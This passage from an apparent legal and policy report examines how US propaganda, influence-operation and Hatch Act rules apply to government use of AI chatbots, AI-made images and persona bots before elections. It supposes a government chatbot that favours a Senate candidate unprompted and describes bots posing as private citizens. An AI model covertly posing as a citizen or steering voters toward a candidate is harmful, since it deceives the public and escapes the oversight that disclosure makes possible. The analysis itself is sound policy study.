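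GAO doesn't appear to have published a decision on the banners. The agencies can argue that a shutdown notice has an obvious connection with their official duties, and GAO has usually reserved the partisan category for material that is completely political. That argument works for the news that an office is closed, but less well for the words "Radical Left Democrat", which appeared in one of the banners and gave visitors no information about the services they needed. GAO's test also covers material designed to help a political party, and blaming the other party for a shutdown seems a fairly clear example.

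On 7 November 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper held that the Department of Education violated the First Amendment by changing furloughed employees' out-of-office emails to blame Democrats. According to Federal News Network, the ruling rested on the employees' own right not to speak. It therefore doesn't cover a banner that speaks for an agency, but it could apply if an agency had a model answer the public's emails with political messages under the names of civil servants who hadn't agreed to them.

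Kedric Payne of the Campaign Legal Center, who helped represent the employees, told Federal News Network that the shutdown messages "could have been a test run" for an election year. Agencies have since seen that posting the banners brought no consequences.

### AI-made images and videos

The White House has posted AI-made pictures openly. In March 2025 it posted a picture on its official X account of a weeping woman whom immigration agents had arrested, drawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In January 2026 it posted a photograph of an arrested protester that had been altered to make the protester appear to be crying.

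GAO doesn't appear to have ruled on any AI-made image or video, but its existing decisions suggest that these two posts would not count as covert propaganda, because both appeared under the White House's name. The rider doesn't require agencies to tell the truth or to label fakes. The doctored photograph misled people about what had happened to the protester. Many would consider that worse than misleading them about who wrote a message on clean water, but GAO has no category for this kind of deception.

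Messages from invented people are a harder case. Suppose the Department of Agriculture posts a video under its own logo in which an AI-generated farmer praises a new tariff. GAO has defined covert propaganda to include material that an agency circulates as the "ostensible position" of someone outside the agency, and the farmer's praise arguably fits. But viewers would know the department had posted the video, and GAO has usually been satisfied when viewers know the source. The department would be safer if it said the farmer wasn't real.

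The Office of Special Counsel has acted on one use of AI for political material, but that case concerned an employee's own campaign. The office's *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs worker who ran for partisan office and used government resources, including a licensed copy of Microsoft's Copilot, to make campaign flyers.

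### Why the government may argue for its policies

The First Amendment limits government regulation of private speech but generally does not restrict the government's own speech, as the Supreme Court held in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). Governments could hardly work without this freedom. A health department has to be able to say that smoking is dangerous without giving tobacco companies equal time, and voters need to hear what officials want to do and why. GAO also accepts this, and gives agencies wide discretion to explain and defend their policies.

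The usual check on government speech is political, since people who dislike what officials say can vote against them. That check works only if people know that officials are speaking, which is the best argument for GAO's insistence on disclosure. The Constitution may not require disclosure. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), cattle producers objected to paying for beef advertisements that a federal programme controlled, many of which named "America's Beef Producers" as their source. The Court held that the advertisements were government speech, and that for the producers' claim it didn't matter whether the audience knew. Justice Souter argued in dissent that the government should have to identify itself as the speaker. The duty to disclose therefore rests mainly on the rider, which Congress could drop from any spending law.

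A chatbot also weakens the political check, even if it is openly labelled, because its messages are private. Journalists and opponents can read a published leaflet and answer it. If an agency uses a chatbot to give each of a million people a different argument, nobody outside the agency may know what those arguments are, so opponents can't rebut them.

### Which version of the chatbot would break the law?

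Whether the chatbot in the second test case is legal depends mostly on whether it tells citizens who runs it.

| What the model does | Under GAO's reading | Under the Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as a private citizen and argues for the policy | Illegal | Illegal |
| Hides the agency's role but gives only facts | Illegal | Probably legal |
| Writes posts for supporters to publish as their own | Illegal unless the posts name the agency | Probably illegal if the posts argue for the policy and hide the agency's role |
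| Names the agency and argues for the policy | Legal | Legal |
| Names the agency and tailors its argument to each reader | Legal | Legal |
| Names the agency and urges people to contact Congress about a pending bill | Illegal | Illegal if the campaign is large enough |

The undisclosed bots are the easiest case, because a model that poses as a neighbour both conceals its source and advocates a view. GAO and the Justice Department should therefore agree that it is covert propaganda. Hiring a company to run the bots wouldn't exempt the agency, because the rider covers contractors. But if a private group ran its own bots using information the agency had freely given it, the Pentagon decision of 2009 suggests that the agency would not be violating the rider.

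An agency can make an illegal campaign legal by briefly identifying itself as the source. In 2015, GAO accepted a Twitter handle at the end of a tweet as sufficient disclosure, so one line at the start of a chat, such as "This is the Department of Agriculture's assistant", would probably be enough. The line wouldn't have to say that the assistant was an AI model, because GAO's test concerns who is responsible for a message, not what produced it.

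Tailoring a message makes no legal difference under either reading. The Privacy Act may limit the records an agency can use to tailor its arguments, but no spending rule requires the agency to tell everyone the same thing. This gap may be less serious than it sounds, since tailoring made the models only slightly more persuasive in the British experiment.

A label may not make the model much less persuasive, since open persuasion worked well in the experiments by Velez and colleagues and by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. But neither study told people that their own government was behind the model. Knowing that might put many of them off, which would give an agency a reason to leave the label out.

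GAO would have trouble finding out whether a chatbot had named the agency to every user or left the name out for the people most likely to distrust it. GAO could judge the Medicare stories from a script and the EPA's campaign from a public web page, but a chatbot's messages exist only in its users' chats and the agency's logs, so GAO would need those logs.

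## May the military or intelligence agencies run influence campaigns at home?

The propaganda rider applies to the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department, like every other agency. These three also employ people to influence opinion abroad, and four further rules are meant to keep that work away from Americans. All four depend on what officials intend, so a message written for foreigners can lawfully reach Americans.

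| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Mundt Act, as amended | Using certain funds "to influence public opinion in the United States" | The State Department and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America | Every other agency; Americans who see material made for foreigners |
| Covert action statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093(f) | Covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media" | Any agency that conducts covert action | Campaigns with no foreign aim; work the government acknowledges; traditional military activities |
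| Pentagon propaganda ban, 10 U.S.C. 2241a | Spending "for publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that no law specifically authorises | The whole Defense Department, including the NSA | A definition of propaganda; messages meant for people abroad |
| Executive Order 12333, section 2.13 | The same conduct as the covert action statute, in the same words | Any agency that conducts covert action | The same gaps as the statute |

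### Did Congress legalise domestic propaganda in 2012?

Many people believe that Congress legalised government propaganda at home when it amended the Smith-Mundt Act. A press release from Sen. Mike Lee's office, *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025), presents his bill as restoring protections that Americans lost under President Obama. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) describes the State Department's ban as "overturned in 2013".

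The original Act of 1948 authorised the government to tell foreigners about the United States. It did not explicitly ban distributing the same material at home, according to the Cold War Radio Museum, and Congress added a ban later. By the time of the amendment, the law separately barred the government's foreign information agency from spending money to influence American opinion and from distributing its programmes inside the country.

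In a defence bill passed at the end of 2012, Congress dropped the ban on domestic distribution but kept the ban on influence. The change took effect in July 2013. The U.S. Code still forbids the State Department and the broadcasting agency to use their foreign information programmes to influence Americans, but it allows them to use any medium even if "a United States domestic audience is or may be thereby exposed". They may also make newer programmes available to Americans, though the amendment did not authorise them to release older material. Under the broadcasting agency's guidelines (USAGM, 2019), its networks may seek to reach only foreign audiences abroad.

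Representative Thomas Massie, who wants to repeal the amendment, describes it more accurately than most critics. His office's *Rep. Massie Introduces Bill to Protect Americans from Federally Funded Propaganda* says that the amendment ended a prohibition on "exposing American audiences" to federal propaganda. The Act never punished news organisations for their content, as PolitiFact pointed out in a fact check, though another popular but less accurate version of the story says it did.

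The critics have a point about enforcement, though. Under the old rule, an investigator could check whether a station in Ohio had broadcast a Voice of America programme without asking what anyone intended. Now the agency can answer that it made the programme for foreigners and that some Americans happened to hear it. But the old rule was hard to defend once broadcasters moved online, since a website for listeners in Kenya is also open to readers in Ohio. Restoring it also would not restrict the Pentagon, because the Smith-Mundt restrictions apply to "no other department or agency".

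### What counts as covert action

The covert action statute seems broader, since it protects politics, opinion, policy and the media, and binds any agency. But it applies only to covert action, which the U.S. Code defines as activity meant to influence conditions "abroad" where officials intend to keep the government's role hidden.

The CIA would break the rule if it secretly placed articles supporting a war in European newspapers, hoping that American papers would repeat them. If it merely expected some American papers to repeat them, it could argue that it didn't intend this.

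A secret campaign to persuade Americans to support a tax cut probably isn't covert action, because it has nothing to do with conditions abroad. The clause that sounds most like a ban on secret domestic influence would therefore do little to stop a purely domestic campaign. The Church Committee called the FBI's COINTELPRO covert action, but most of that programme would fall outside the present definition. Other legal limits would still apply. Intelligence agencies may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has authorised the funds for it, and the president can approve a covert action only to support foreign policy objectives. The rider would apply too.

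The exception for "traditional" military activities covers much of the Pentagon's secret influence work. A defence law passed in 2019 classifies clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional military activities. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, Congress wrote these definitions partly to settle which of its committees oversee which activities. Protecting American voters wasn't their main purpose.

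Executive Order 12333 repeats both the clause and the definition, so its ban adds almost nothing while the statute exists. Section 2.9 of the order, as numbered in the White House text, may be more useful against chatbots. It restricts people acting for an intelligence agency from joining an American organisation without disclosing whom they work for. It also forbids them to take part in order to influence the organisation or its members, unless the organisation is made up mainly of foreigners and acts for a foreign power, or they are acting for the FBI in a lawful investigation.

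Section 2.9 would probably forbid an NSA officer from using a model to run a false persona in a local party's online group and argue with its members. The section would be harder to apply if the model posted on an open platform, where there is no organisation to join. These rules restrict the FBI the least, because it belongs to neither the State Department nor the Pentagon, its domestic work usually isn't covert action, and it has its own exception to section 2.9.

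### The Pentagon's permanent ban

Congress enacted a separate propaganda ban for the Defense Department in October 2009, a few months after GAO had cleared the Pentagon's programme for retired officers who appeared on television. The ban is worded much like the rider, but it is permanent and part of the U.S. Code. It also requires exceptions to be "specifically authorized by law", so a general duty to keep the public informed may not be enough.

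The phrase "within the United States" could refer to where the military spends the money or to where it wants to influence people. The second reading makes more sense because Special Operations Command has its headquarters in Tampa, Florida, and a ban on everything written there would prohibit much of the foreign influence work that Congress pays for. Reason (2025) put the Pentagon's request for such work at over $209 million for fiscal year 2026. So the ban depends on the intended audience, and a post meant for Yemen doesn't become illegal because an American reads it.

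### How foreign campaigns reach Americans

The Pentagon has run news-style websites for foreign readers since about 2008. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of well over 100 accounts, many with fake identities, that pushed pro-Western messages, and the Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of its secret online campaigns. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), by one of those researchers, traces seven newer sites to the same ecosystem. The contractor behind the original sites was running Google advertisements for all seven, although that doesn't prove who in the military controls them. Posts from the sites' main X accounts had more than 67 million views in total.

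One of the seven sites, BlueShift News, publishes in English about space. The Intercept found that two others, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, mark their English pages as British. A researcher who studied the older network in 2015 said the military did the same there because it wanted to avoid any suggestion that it was targeting Americans. The label might help the Pentagon show that it doesn't intend to target Americans, but people in the United States can still open the pages.

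Americans do come across these sites. In March 2026, a user of the conservative American message board FreeRepublic shared an Al-Fassel article on the day it came out. Several entries in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia, cite Al-Fassel as a source. People who read its claims there are less likely to see the notice on its "About" page that discloses US government funding. When users on X asked the chatbot Grok to check posts from the network, it assessed the individual claims, but in the replies DiResta reviewed it never mentioned who paid for the posts.

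The known spillover to Americans is small. Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America, got more than 56 million views from 227 posts in Spanish, or about 247,000 per post. Its English account posted similar articles and got 18 views per post. DiResta concludes that the network bought its Spanish audience through advertising. Posting in English therefore isn't enough to reach many Americans, even if a model writes the posts for almost nothing. Advertising records may also be the best evidence of intent, because advertisers choose where their messages appear. Al-Fassel targeted Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt separately in its advertisements on Meta's platforms. A campaign that targeted a U.S. state, such as Ohio, would be much harder to explain as foreign.

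Military influence campaigns already use generative AI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) describes La Tilde, a site in Spanish and English that a defence official attributed to the special operations command for Central and South America. An AI-detection service flagged some of its articles as machine-written, though such services make mistakes. The site's operators seem to be planning editions for seven countries, including Jamaica and Guyana. English is the official language of both, so the military has a good reason to publish in English, which any American can also read.

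### When a model chooses whom to answer

A system that replies to people could cause more spillover than a website, because it wouldn't need to attract readers or buy advertisements. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) quotes a list of technology that Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years, including AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The software would collect online posts, answer them and "suppress dissenting arguments". It would also look up the profiles of people who try to discredit the military's messages, and use what it finds to write messages aimed at them personally.

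Some of those critics will be Americans, since American academics and journalists are among the people who have done most to discredit the Pentagon's sites. An account on X often doesn't show the user's nationality, so an agent told to answer everyone who attacks a message about Iran could easily end up arguing with a student in Michigan.

At that point the student is a target, even though it may be that no official chose her or knew she existed. The military could say that it meant to influence Iranians and the model made an error. The Pentagon's ban is hard to apply here because it depends on somebody deciding whom a message is for. If officials knew that the agent kept answering Americans and left it running, an investigator could reasonably infer a domestic purpose. But if nobody had checked, there would be little evidence of what anyone intended.

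A spokesman for the command told The Intercept that its online operations "do not target the American public" and that Pentagon rules require human oversight of AI. The list describes tools the command wants to acquire. There is a serious case for building them. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND argues that China and Russia already use AI to run influence campaigns, and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. A ban on any message that might reach an American would leave the military unable to reply on the platforms where those campaigns take place.

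RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve US Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), written to help the Pentagon buy these tools, warns that it is "increasingly challenging to avoid affecting US persons", in a passage quoted by The Sociable. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that AI tends to make influence campaigns "stupider, not more effective". That may be true of cheap websites, but it is hard to reconcile with the British experiments, in which models out-argued professional canvassers.

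### The same chatbot in two departments

Suppose a military psychological operations unit runs the chatbot in the second test case to build support for strikes in the Caribbean. If the unit hides that it is the source, the campaign breaks the Pentagon's ban and the rider. The Smith-Mundt Act doesn't apply to the military. The covert action clauses might apply because the strikes are abroad. The unit would claim the exception for traditional military activities, but that claim looks weak because persuading American voters isn't a traditional job of the armed forces.

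If a label at the start identifies the model as the Pentagon's, the answer is less certain. GAO lets agencies defend their policies openly under the rider, and it would probably read the similar wording of the Pentagon's ban the same way. The military's public affairs offices already speak to Americans in its name, and they are adopting AI. *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* (Rayno, 2026) describes reservists in New Jersey learning to produce news articles quickly with the Pentagon's AI platform. A public affairs office could therefore probably run the labelled chatbot. Pentagon policy generally bars the psychological operations unit from addressing American audiences, even if the label satisfies the statute, though the defence secretary could change that policy.

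If the Department of Agriculture used the same model to win support for a tariff, none of the four rules would apply, because the department isn't part of the Pentagon or the State Department and its campaign isn't covert action. The rider would still apply, but the department could satisfy it by naming itself as the source.

The State Department is the exception among civilian departments. If it paid for the chatbot with funds for its foreign information programmes, the campaign would be illegal even if clearly labelled, because the Smith-Mundt Act forbids using that money to influence Americans, whether openly or covertly. The department could still use other funds to explain its policies to the public, subject to the rider.

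The answers differ by agency because Congress wrote the special rules for agencies that had professional persuaders, foreign-language broadcasters and secret budgets. The Department of Agriculture had press officers and leaflets, so requiring it to identify itself as the source of its messages may have seemed enough. The department can now buy a highly persuasive model, possibly from the same company that supplies the Pentagon.

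## Does the Hatch Act stop officials from using AI for electioneering?

The Department of Agriculture may use a labelled chatbot to argue for a tariff, but its staff may not use the chatbot to argue for a senator who supports the tariff. The main law behind this distinction is the Hatch Act of 1939, which limits the political activity of federal employees. Because the Act regulates people, applying it to AI requires identifying an employee responsible for the model's output.

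### What the Act forbids

The Office of Special Counsel defines political activity as activity directed toward the success or failure of a political party, partisan candidate or partisan group (*Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC’s Hatch Act Enforcement*, 2024). This definition excludes ballot measures and nonpartisan elections, such as many school board races.

The U.S. Code lets federal employees take part in campaigns, with some limits that apply even off duty. They may not run for partisan office, use their official authority to affect an election or, in general, raise political money. They also may not press people with business before their agency, such as grant applicants, to take part in politics or stay out of it. A separate section bans all political activity on duty, in a government building or vehicle, or while wearing a uniform or official badge.

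Stricter rules apply to career senior executives and to employees of several agencies, including ones that conduct surveillance, such as the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. These employees may vote and voice opinions, but they may not work for a party or campaign, even off duty.

The Justice Department itself set some of the stricter rules for its political appointees. A memorandum from President Clinton, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code, gave the attorney general the power to limit their political activities. Newhouse's *Attorney general violated Hatch Act ethics rules, nonprofit says* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Public Citizen filed a complaint after Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke at an August 2026 rally for the Republican candidate for governor of New York.

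### Who is exempt

The Hatch Act does not cover the president or the vice president. A president in the Oval Office could ask a model to write an attack advert without violating the Act, but an aide who used official authority to spread the advert could still violate it.

Some White House staff and Senate-confirmed officials may engage in politics on duty if the Treasury doesn't pay the costs, according to PolicyRisk's *Political Activities on Duty; Prohibition*. This partial exemption helps explain why cabinet members can appear at rallies. *Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail. Are They Allowed To?* (Greene, 2026) describes the commerce and interior secretaries joining President Trump in Alaska that October to support a Republican senator. But exempt officials still may not use their official authority to affect the result of an election.

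The cost condition is awkward to apply to AI. If the White House pays for a model by the token, an aide who uses it to draft campaign speeches adds slightly to the government's bill. But the regulations exclude costs the government would have incurred anyway, so under a flat-fee licence, the aide could argue that the drafting adds no cost.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which is unrelated to the special counsels who run criminal investigations for the Justice Department. If the office finds a violation, it can issue a warning, negotiate a settlement or file charges with the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes about federal employment. The penalties are reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal, a ban from federal jobs for up to five years, and a fine of up to $1,000 before inflation adjustments.

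For Senate-confirmed officials in policy positions, the office instead sends its findings to the president, who decides whether to act. A reasonable argument for this is that cabinet members answer to the president, and a board that could remove them would weaken his control of the executive branch. But a violation by a cabinet member usually helps the president's own party, so he has little reason to punish it.

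Senior White House aides fall between these groups because the president appoints them without Senate approval. The Office of Special Counsel used to report such aides to the president because it worried that the Board might lack jurisdiction over them. In 2024 the office announced that it would take their cases to the Board instead, and that November it charged President Biden's domestic policy adviser with soliciting political donations, according to its *OSC Files Hatch Act Complaint Against Senior White House Official* (2024). Under President Trump, the office withdrew this policy in its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025).

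According to the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Regarding Jurisdiction Over Former Employees* (2025), the office also stopped filing new cases against former employees in April 2025, but resumed after a judge at the Board ruled that the Board could hear them. Jurisdiction over former employees matters because senior officials often leave before an investigation ends.

The table shows cases from the last three administrations. Most of the details come from CREW's letter *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) and Government Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026). CREW is a watchdog group that has filed complaints against officials of both parties.

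| Official | President | File number, where known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellyanne Conway, White House counsellor | Trump | – | The office recommended her removal in 2019; the president kept her |
| Sonny Perdue, agriculture secretary | Trump | – | Violation found; reprimand in 2020 |
| Lynne Patton, housing official | Trump | – | Four-year ban from federal jobs and a $1,000 fine in 2021 |
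| Jen Psaki, press secretary | Biden | HA-22-000004 | Violation found in 2021 |
| Carlos Del Toro, navy secretary | Biden | – | Violation found, for criticising Trump in interviews |
| Martin O'Malley, Social Security commissioner | Biden | HA-25-000080 | Violation found in April 2025, after he had left |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Trump | HA-25-000650 | Open after a year, as of August 2026 |
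| Karoline Leavitt, Scott Bessent, Peter Navarro and Kristi Noem | Trump | HA-26-000139 and HA-26-000143 to 145 | Open after ten months, as of August 2026 |

The Office of Special Counsel has found violations in administrations of both parties. Its *OSC Issues Hatch Act Report Documenting Violations* (2021) covers 13 senior officials from the first Trump administration, some of whom broke the law in connection with the 2020 Republican convention. But among the officials in the table, only Patton received a penalty heavier than a reprimand, and she was not Senate-confirmed.

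Less senior employees are more likely to lose pay. A political appointee at the Labor Department under Biden accepted an unpaid 10-day suspension for backing a candidate on an official call, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Two Federal Employees Agree to Suspensions Without Pay* (2023). Another employee received a 30-day suspension for political messages on official platforms, according to the office's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026).

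### The two enforcement bodies in 2026

Charles Baldis, a former Republican Senate staffer, has led the Office of Special Counsel since spring 2025, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2026. He told senators that in fiscal year 2025 the office issued more than 750 advisory opinions and took enforcement action in dozens of cases. CREW replied that the office had not resolved the complaints against the most senior officials, which concerned public interviews and posts that are easy to review. The office says it doesn't comment on open cases.

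CREW points out that the office finished its report on O'Malley within seven months of his violation. Although one quick case doesn't establish bias, this appears to be the only report against a Senate-confirmed appointee that the office had released since January 2025, and it concerned an official from the previous administration. Newhouse reported in *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up* (2026) that the office had received further complaints about Blanche and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy by mid-September. Later that month, the office declined to discipline anyone over the shutdown messages that blamed Democrats.

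The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats but only two members, both Republicans, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. If either member steps aside from a case, the Board can't rule. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this happened in about 40% of employees' appeals from decisions by the Board's judges. Bednar (2026) calls the Board "a shell of its former self" in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*.

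However, the members won't necessarily vote along party lines. One of the two, Henry Kerner, was the special counsel who recommended Conway's removal in 2019. The Board's condition also matters little for cabinet members, because their cases go to the president.

### Election crimes

The Hatch Act carries no prison sentence, but several criminal statutes cover similar conduct.

| Statute | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Maximum prison term |
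|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 594 | Intimidating or coercing voters in a federal election | Anyone | One year |
| 18 U.S.C. 595 | Using official authority to affect a federal election | Federal administrators, and state or local ones in federally funded work | One year |
| 18 U.S.C. 600 | Promising a federal job, contract or benefit as a reward for political support | Anyone | One year |
| 18 U.S.C. 607 | Soliciting political donations in a federal workplace | Federal officials, expressly including the president and vice president | Three years |
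| 18 U.S.C. 610 | Coercing federal employees to take part in politics or stay out of it | Anyone | Three years |

Officials who had a benefits chatbot tell farmers that their relief payments were a reward for backing a candidate could face prosecution under Section 600 as well as a Hatch Act complaint. Ordinary persuasion is harder to prosecute because Section 595, the closest fit, requires proof that an official meant to affect the election.

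The prosecutor would also answer to the president's attorney general. Pagliery reported in *The Justice Department Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps* (2026) that in June 2026 the department appeared to be scrapping the command centre it normally uses to monitor Election Day emergencies. The centre doesn't exist to police chatbots, but its apparent closure suggests that election enforcement wasn't a priority.

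### An employee who prompts a model

Employees who produce campaign material at work break the Hatch Act whether they write it themselves or ask a model to. The clearest example is the Veterans Affairs worker who used the department's copy of Microsoft's Copilot to make flyers. The Office of Special Counsel alleges that the worker used agency resources, on duty or in the workplace, for the worker's own partisan campaign and four others.

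The law is less clear if an employee uses the agency's AI licence at home in the evening. The Act lists government buildings and vehicles but not software, so the employee may have broken only the general ethics rule against misusing government property. It is also unclear whether an employee breaks the Act by setting up an AI agent on Sunday that posts for a candidate throughout the working week, because the posts go out during office hours but the employee does nothing political on duty. The Office of Special Counsel has published opinions on social media and telework, but it doesn't appear to have issued one on AI.

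### A contractor's system

The Act covers people who are employed by or hold office in an agency, which generally excludes contractors. The Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions* include a 2014 opinion that the Act does not cover the private doctors who examine pilots for the Federal Aviation Administration.

If an official tells a contractor to produce campaign messages, the official is using government authority to affect an election and violates the Act, even if the contractor's staff write the prompts. But if the contractor's engineers decide on their own to make the system favor a candidate, the Act probably doesn't apply to anyone involved.

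Other laws fill part of this gap. The propaganda rider bars agencies from paying contractors for purely partisan material. Federal contractors also may not contribute to candidates for federal office, and free campaign work coordinated with a candidate can count as a contribution.

### A chatbot that favours a candidate unprompted

Suppose an agency's chatbot starts telling people that one Senate candidate would protect their benefits, though no official asked for this. The cause could be an opinion learned in training or an excessive tendency to be helpful. Even if the chatbot sways many voters, nobody has violated the Act, because the chatbot is not an employee and no official used authority "for the purpose of" affecting the election.

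A human employee can be suspended for trying to persuade one person, but a chatbot could do the same to 100,000 people without anyone to suspend. Under a settlement that the Office of Special Counsel publicised in February 2026, an employee received a 21-day suspension for trying to persuade a patient on Election Day. While giving her a mental health test that lasted nearly three hours, he repeatedly praised a presidential candidate and said he hoped she would reconsider her views.

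Officials who know about the bias and leave the chatbot running give investigators evidence of purpose, as with a military agent that keeps answering Americans. The office already uses warnings to show that an employee knew the rules. In 2022 it warned a Postal Service employee that any further violation would count as knowing, and in 2026 it charged the employee with a knowing violation. It could similarly warn the person responsible for a biased chatbot, if the agency had put one person in charge.

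A 2025 executive order also requires the language models that agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan. Agencies therefore have a reason to reject a biased model, but the order gives voters no remedy.

### When promoting a policy becomes promoting a candidate

In the second test case, an agency's chatbot argues for a policy before an election. The Act allows this even if the policy is the central issue of the campaign and one party opposes it. The table applies the Act to a chatbot that promotes a tariff, assuming officials planned each line.

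| What the chatbot tells the citizen | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The tariff protects jobs in steel towns | Legal |
| The president is right to keep the tariff (he isn't a candidate) | Legal |
| Your senator, who is running for re-election, voted against the tariff | Disputed |
| Remember the tariff when you vote | Probably illegal |
| Vote for the candidate who will keep the tariff | Illegal |

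The second line becomes riskier once the president is running for re-election, because praise for the policy is harder to separate from praise for the candidate. The Office of Special Counsel has published separate opinions on presidential campaign slogans and on what changed when President Biden announced his candidacy.

Complaints from the 2026 midterms show how officials blur the line in the middle of the table. CREW's *The Trump administration's midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026) describes an FBI video that linked several candidates, labelled by party, to policies it presented as failures. The FBI deleted the video after CREW complained. The Department of Homeland Security attacked a Democratic candidate by name in a press release about the arrest of a man who had reportedly canvassed for her. A Justice Department official went further, posting "Ohio, elect him in November!"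 about a candidate for governor.

CREW argues that the Act requires no "magic words", which must be right, since otherwise an agency could attack a candidate every day as long as it never mentioned voting. But an agency also has to be able to state facts. When a citizen asks an agency's chatbot how her senator voted on the tariff, a truthful answer is a public service. It looks like campaigning if the chatbot volunteers the vote to everyone in that senator's state and to nobody elsewhere.

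The best evidence of electioneering may therefore be the list of people the agency contacts. An agency could have its chatbot discuss only the tariff, never name a candidate, and contact undecided voters in six close districts during the last two weeks of the campaign. Each conversation would look lawful, but the choice of districts would suggest that officials wanted to affect the result. Similarly, a reminder to vote becomes partisan if the agency sends it only to the tariff's supporters. The British petition experiments suggest that such reminders could help a party more than arguments would.

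An outsider would struggle to prove any of this. CREW could base its complaints on television interviews and posts on X, but the instructions used to select the voters would stay inside the agency.

### State laws

The Hatch Act also covers many state and local employees whose work depends on federal grants or loans. In December 2025 the Office of Special Counsel filed complaints alleging political coercion and misuse of office in a sheriff's campaign in Chesapeake, Virginia.

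States have their own versions of the Hatch Act, which differ in whom and what they cover. Louisiana's constitution bars the state's classified civil servants from most political activity, even in their free time, but the ban doesn't cover elected officials. California forbids elected officers, employees and consultants from using public resources for campaigns, including those for ballot measures. Violators can owe up to $1,000 a day plus three times the value of what they used.

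Washington State's law may be the best suited to AI. It bars elected officials and public employees from using an agency's facilities to help a campaign, and it defines facilities to include equipment, staff time and lists of the people an agency serves. An official who fed a list of benefit recipients into a campaign chatbot would be misusing both the list and the agency's equipment. The law does not exempt the governor the way the Hatch Act exempts the president.

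## Which watchdogs can investigate, and how independent are they?

Only someone with access to an agency's systems can see what its staff asked a model to do. Inspectors general have that access. GAO, a federal privacy board, the agencies' own civil liberties officers and the congressional intelligence committees have it to varying degrees. None of them can order an agency to stop using a model.

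| Watchdog | Who can remove its head | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The president, or the agency's head at smaller agencies | Nearly all of its own agency's records | Report to the agency and Congress; refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, unless the courts rule otherwise | Counterterrorism programmes in any agency | Publish findings and advice, if it has enough members |
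| Civil liberties officer | Usually the agency's head | The agency's own programmes, often before they start | Advise; report to Congress |
| GAO | Congress | Most agencies' records, but much less on intelligence | Publish audits and legal decisions |
| Intelligence committees | The House and Senate | Classified programmes, as far as the agencies disclose them | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, write laws and budgets |

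### How an inspector general works

After Watergate, Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments (The Washington Times, 2025), and it created most of the first inspectors general in 1978. The president nominates those at the large departments and the Senate confirms them. At many smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the inspector general. By law, they must be chosen for skills such as auditing, law and investigation, regardless of their politics. An inspector general works under the agency's head, but the head generally can't block an audit or investigation.

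Inspectors general have a right to nearly all of their agency's records. They can also subpoena documents from outsiders, so the Homeland Security inspector general could demand a data broker's sales records or an AI supplier's logs. If the company refused, the inspector general would need a court order to enforce the subpoena. Most inspectors general can't compel testimony from people outside the government, including officials who have resigned, though the Pentagon's can.

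Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the head of their agency, who may add comments but may not change the text. If they report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send that report to Congress within seven days. The public may never see a report on a classified programme.

An inspector general can only recommend changes, for the good reason that an auditor who could veto programmes would end up auditing the results of those vetoes. The agency therefore decides whether to act on a recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had not satisfied its inspector general's 2023 recommendation on phone-location data three years later.

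The heads of some agencies can also halt an inquiry on national security grounds. They include the defence, treasury and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general, and the directors of the CIA and national intelligence. The defence secretary, for example, can stop an audit that needs access to intelligence matters if he finds this necessary to preserve national security. Congress must then be notified. Agency heads seem to have used this power very rarely, perhaps because the notice would draw attention to the programme. But these officials oversee the FBI, ICE and the NSA, so they could halt an inquiry into most of the surveillance relevant to this report.

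### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". All but two cabinet departments lost their inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The exceptions were Justice and Homeland Security, the departments most likely to make a list of protesters.

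The law lets a president remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but he must tell Congress why. After Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying only that he had lost confidence in them, Congress in 2022 required the president to give it 30 days' notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (court ruling on the 2025 dismissals, quoted in Law & Crime). Trump gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

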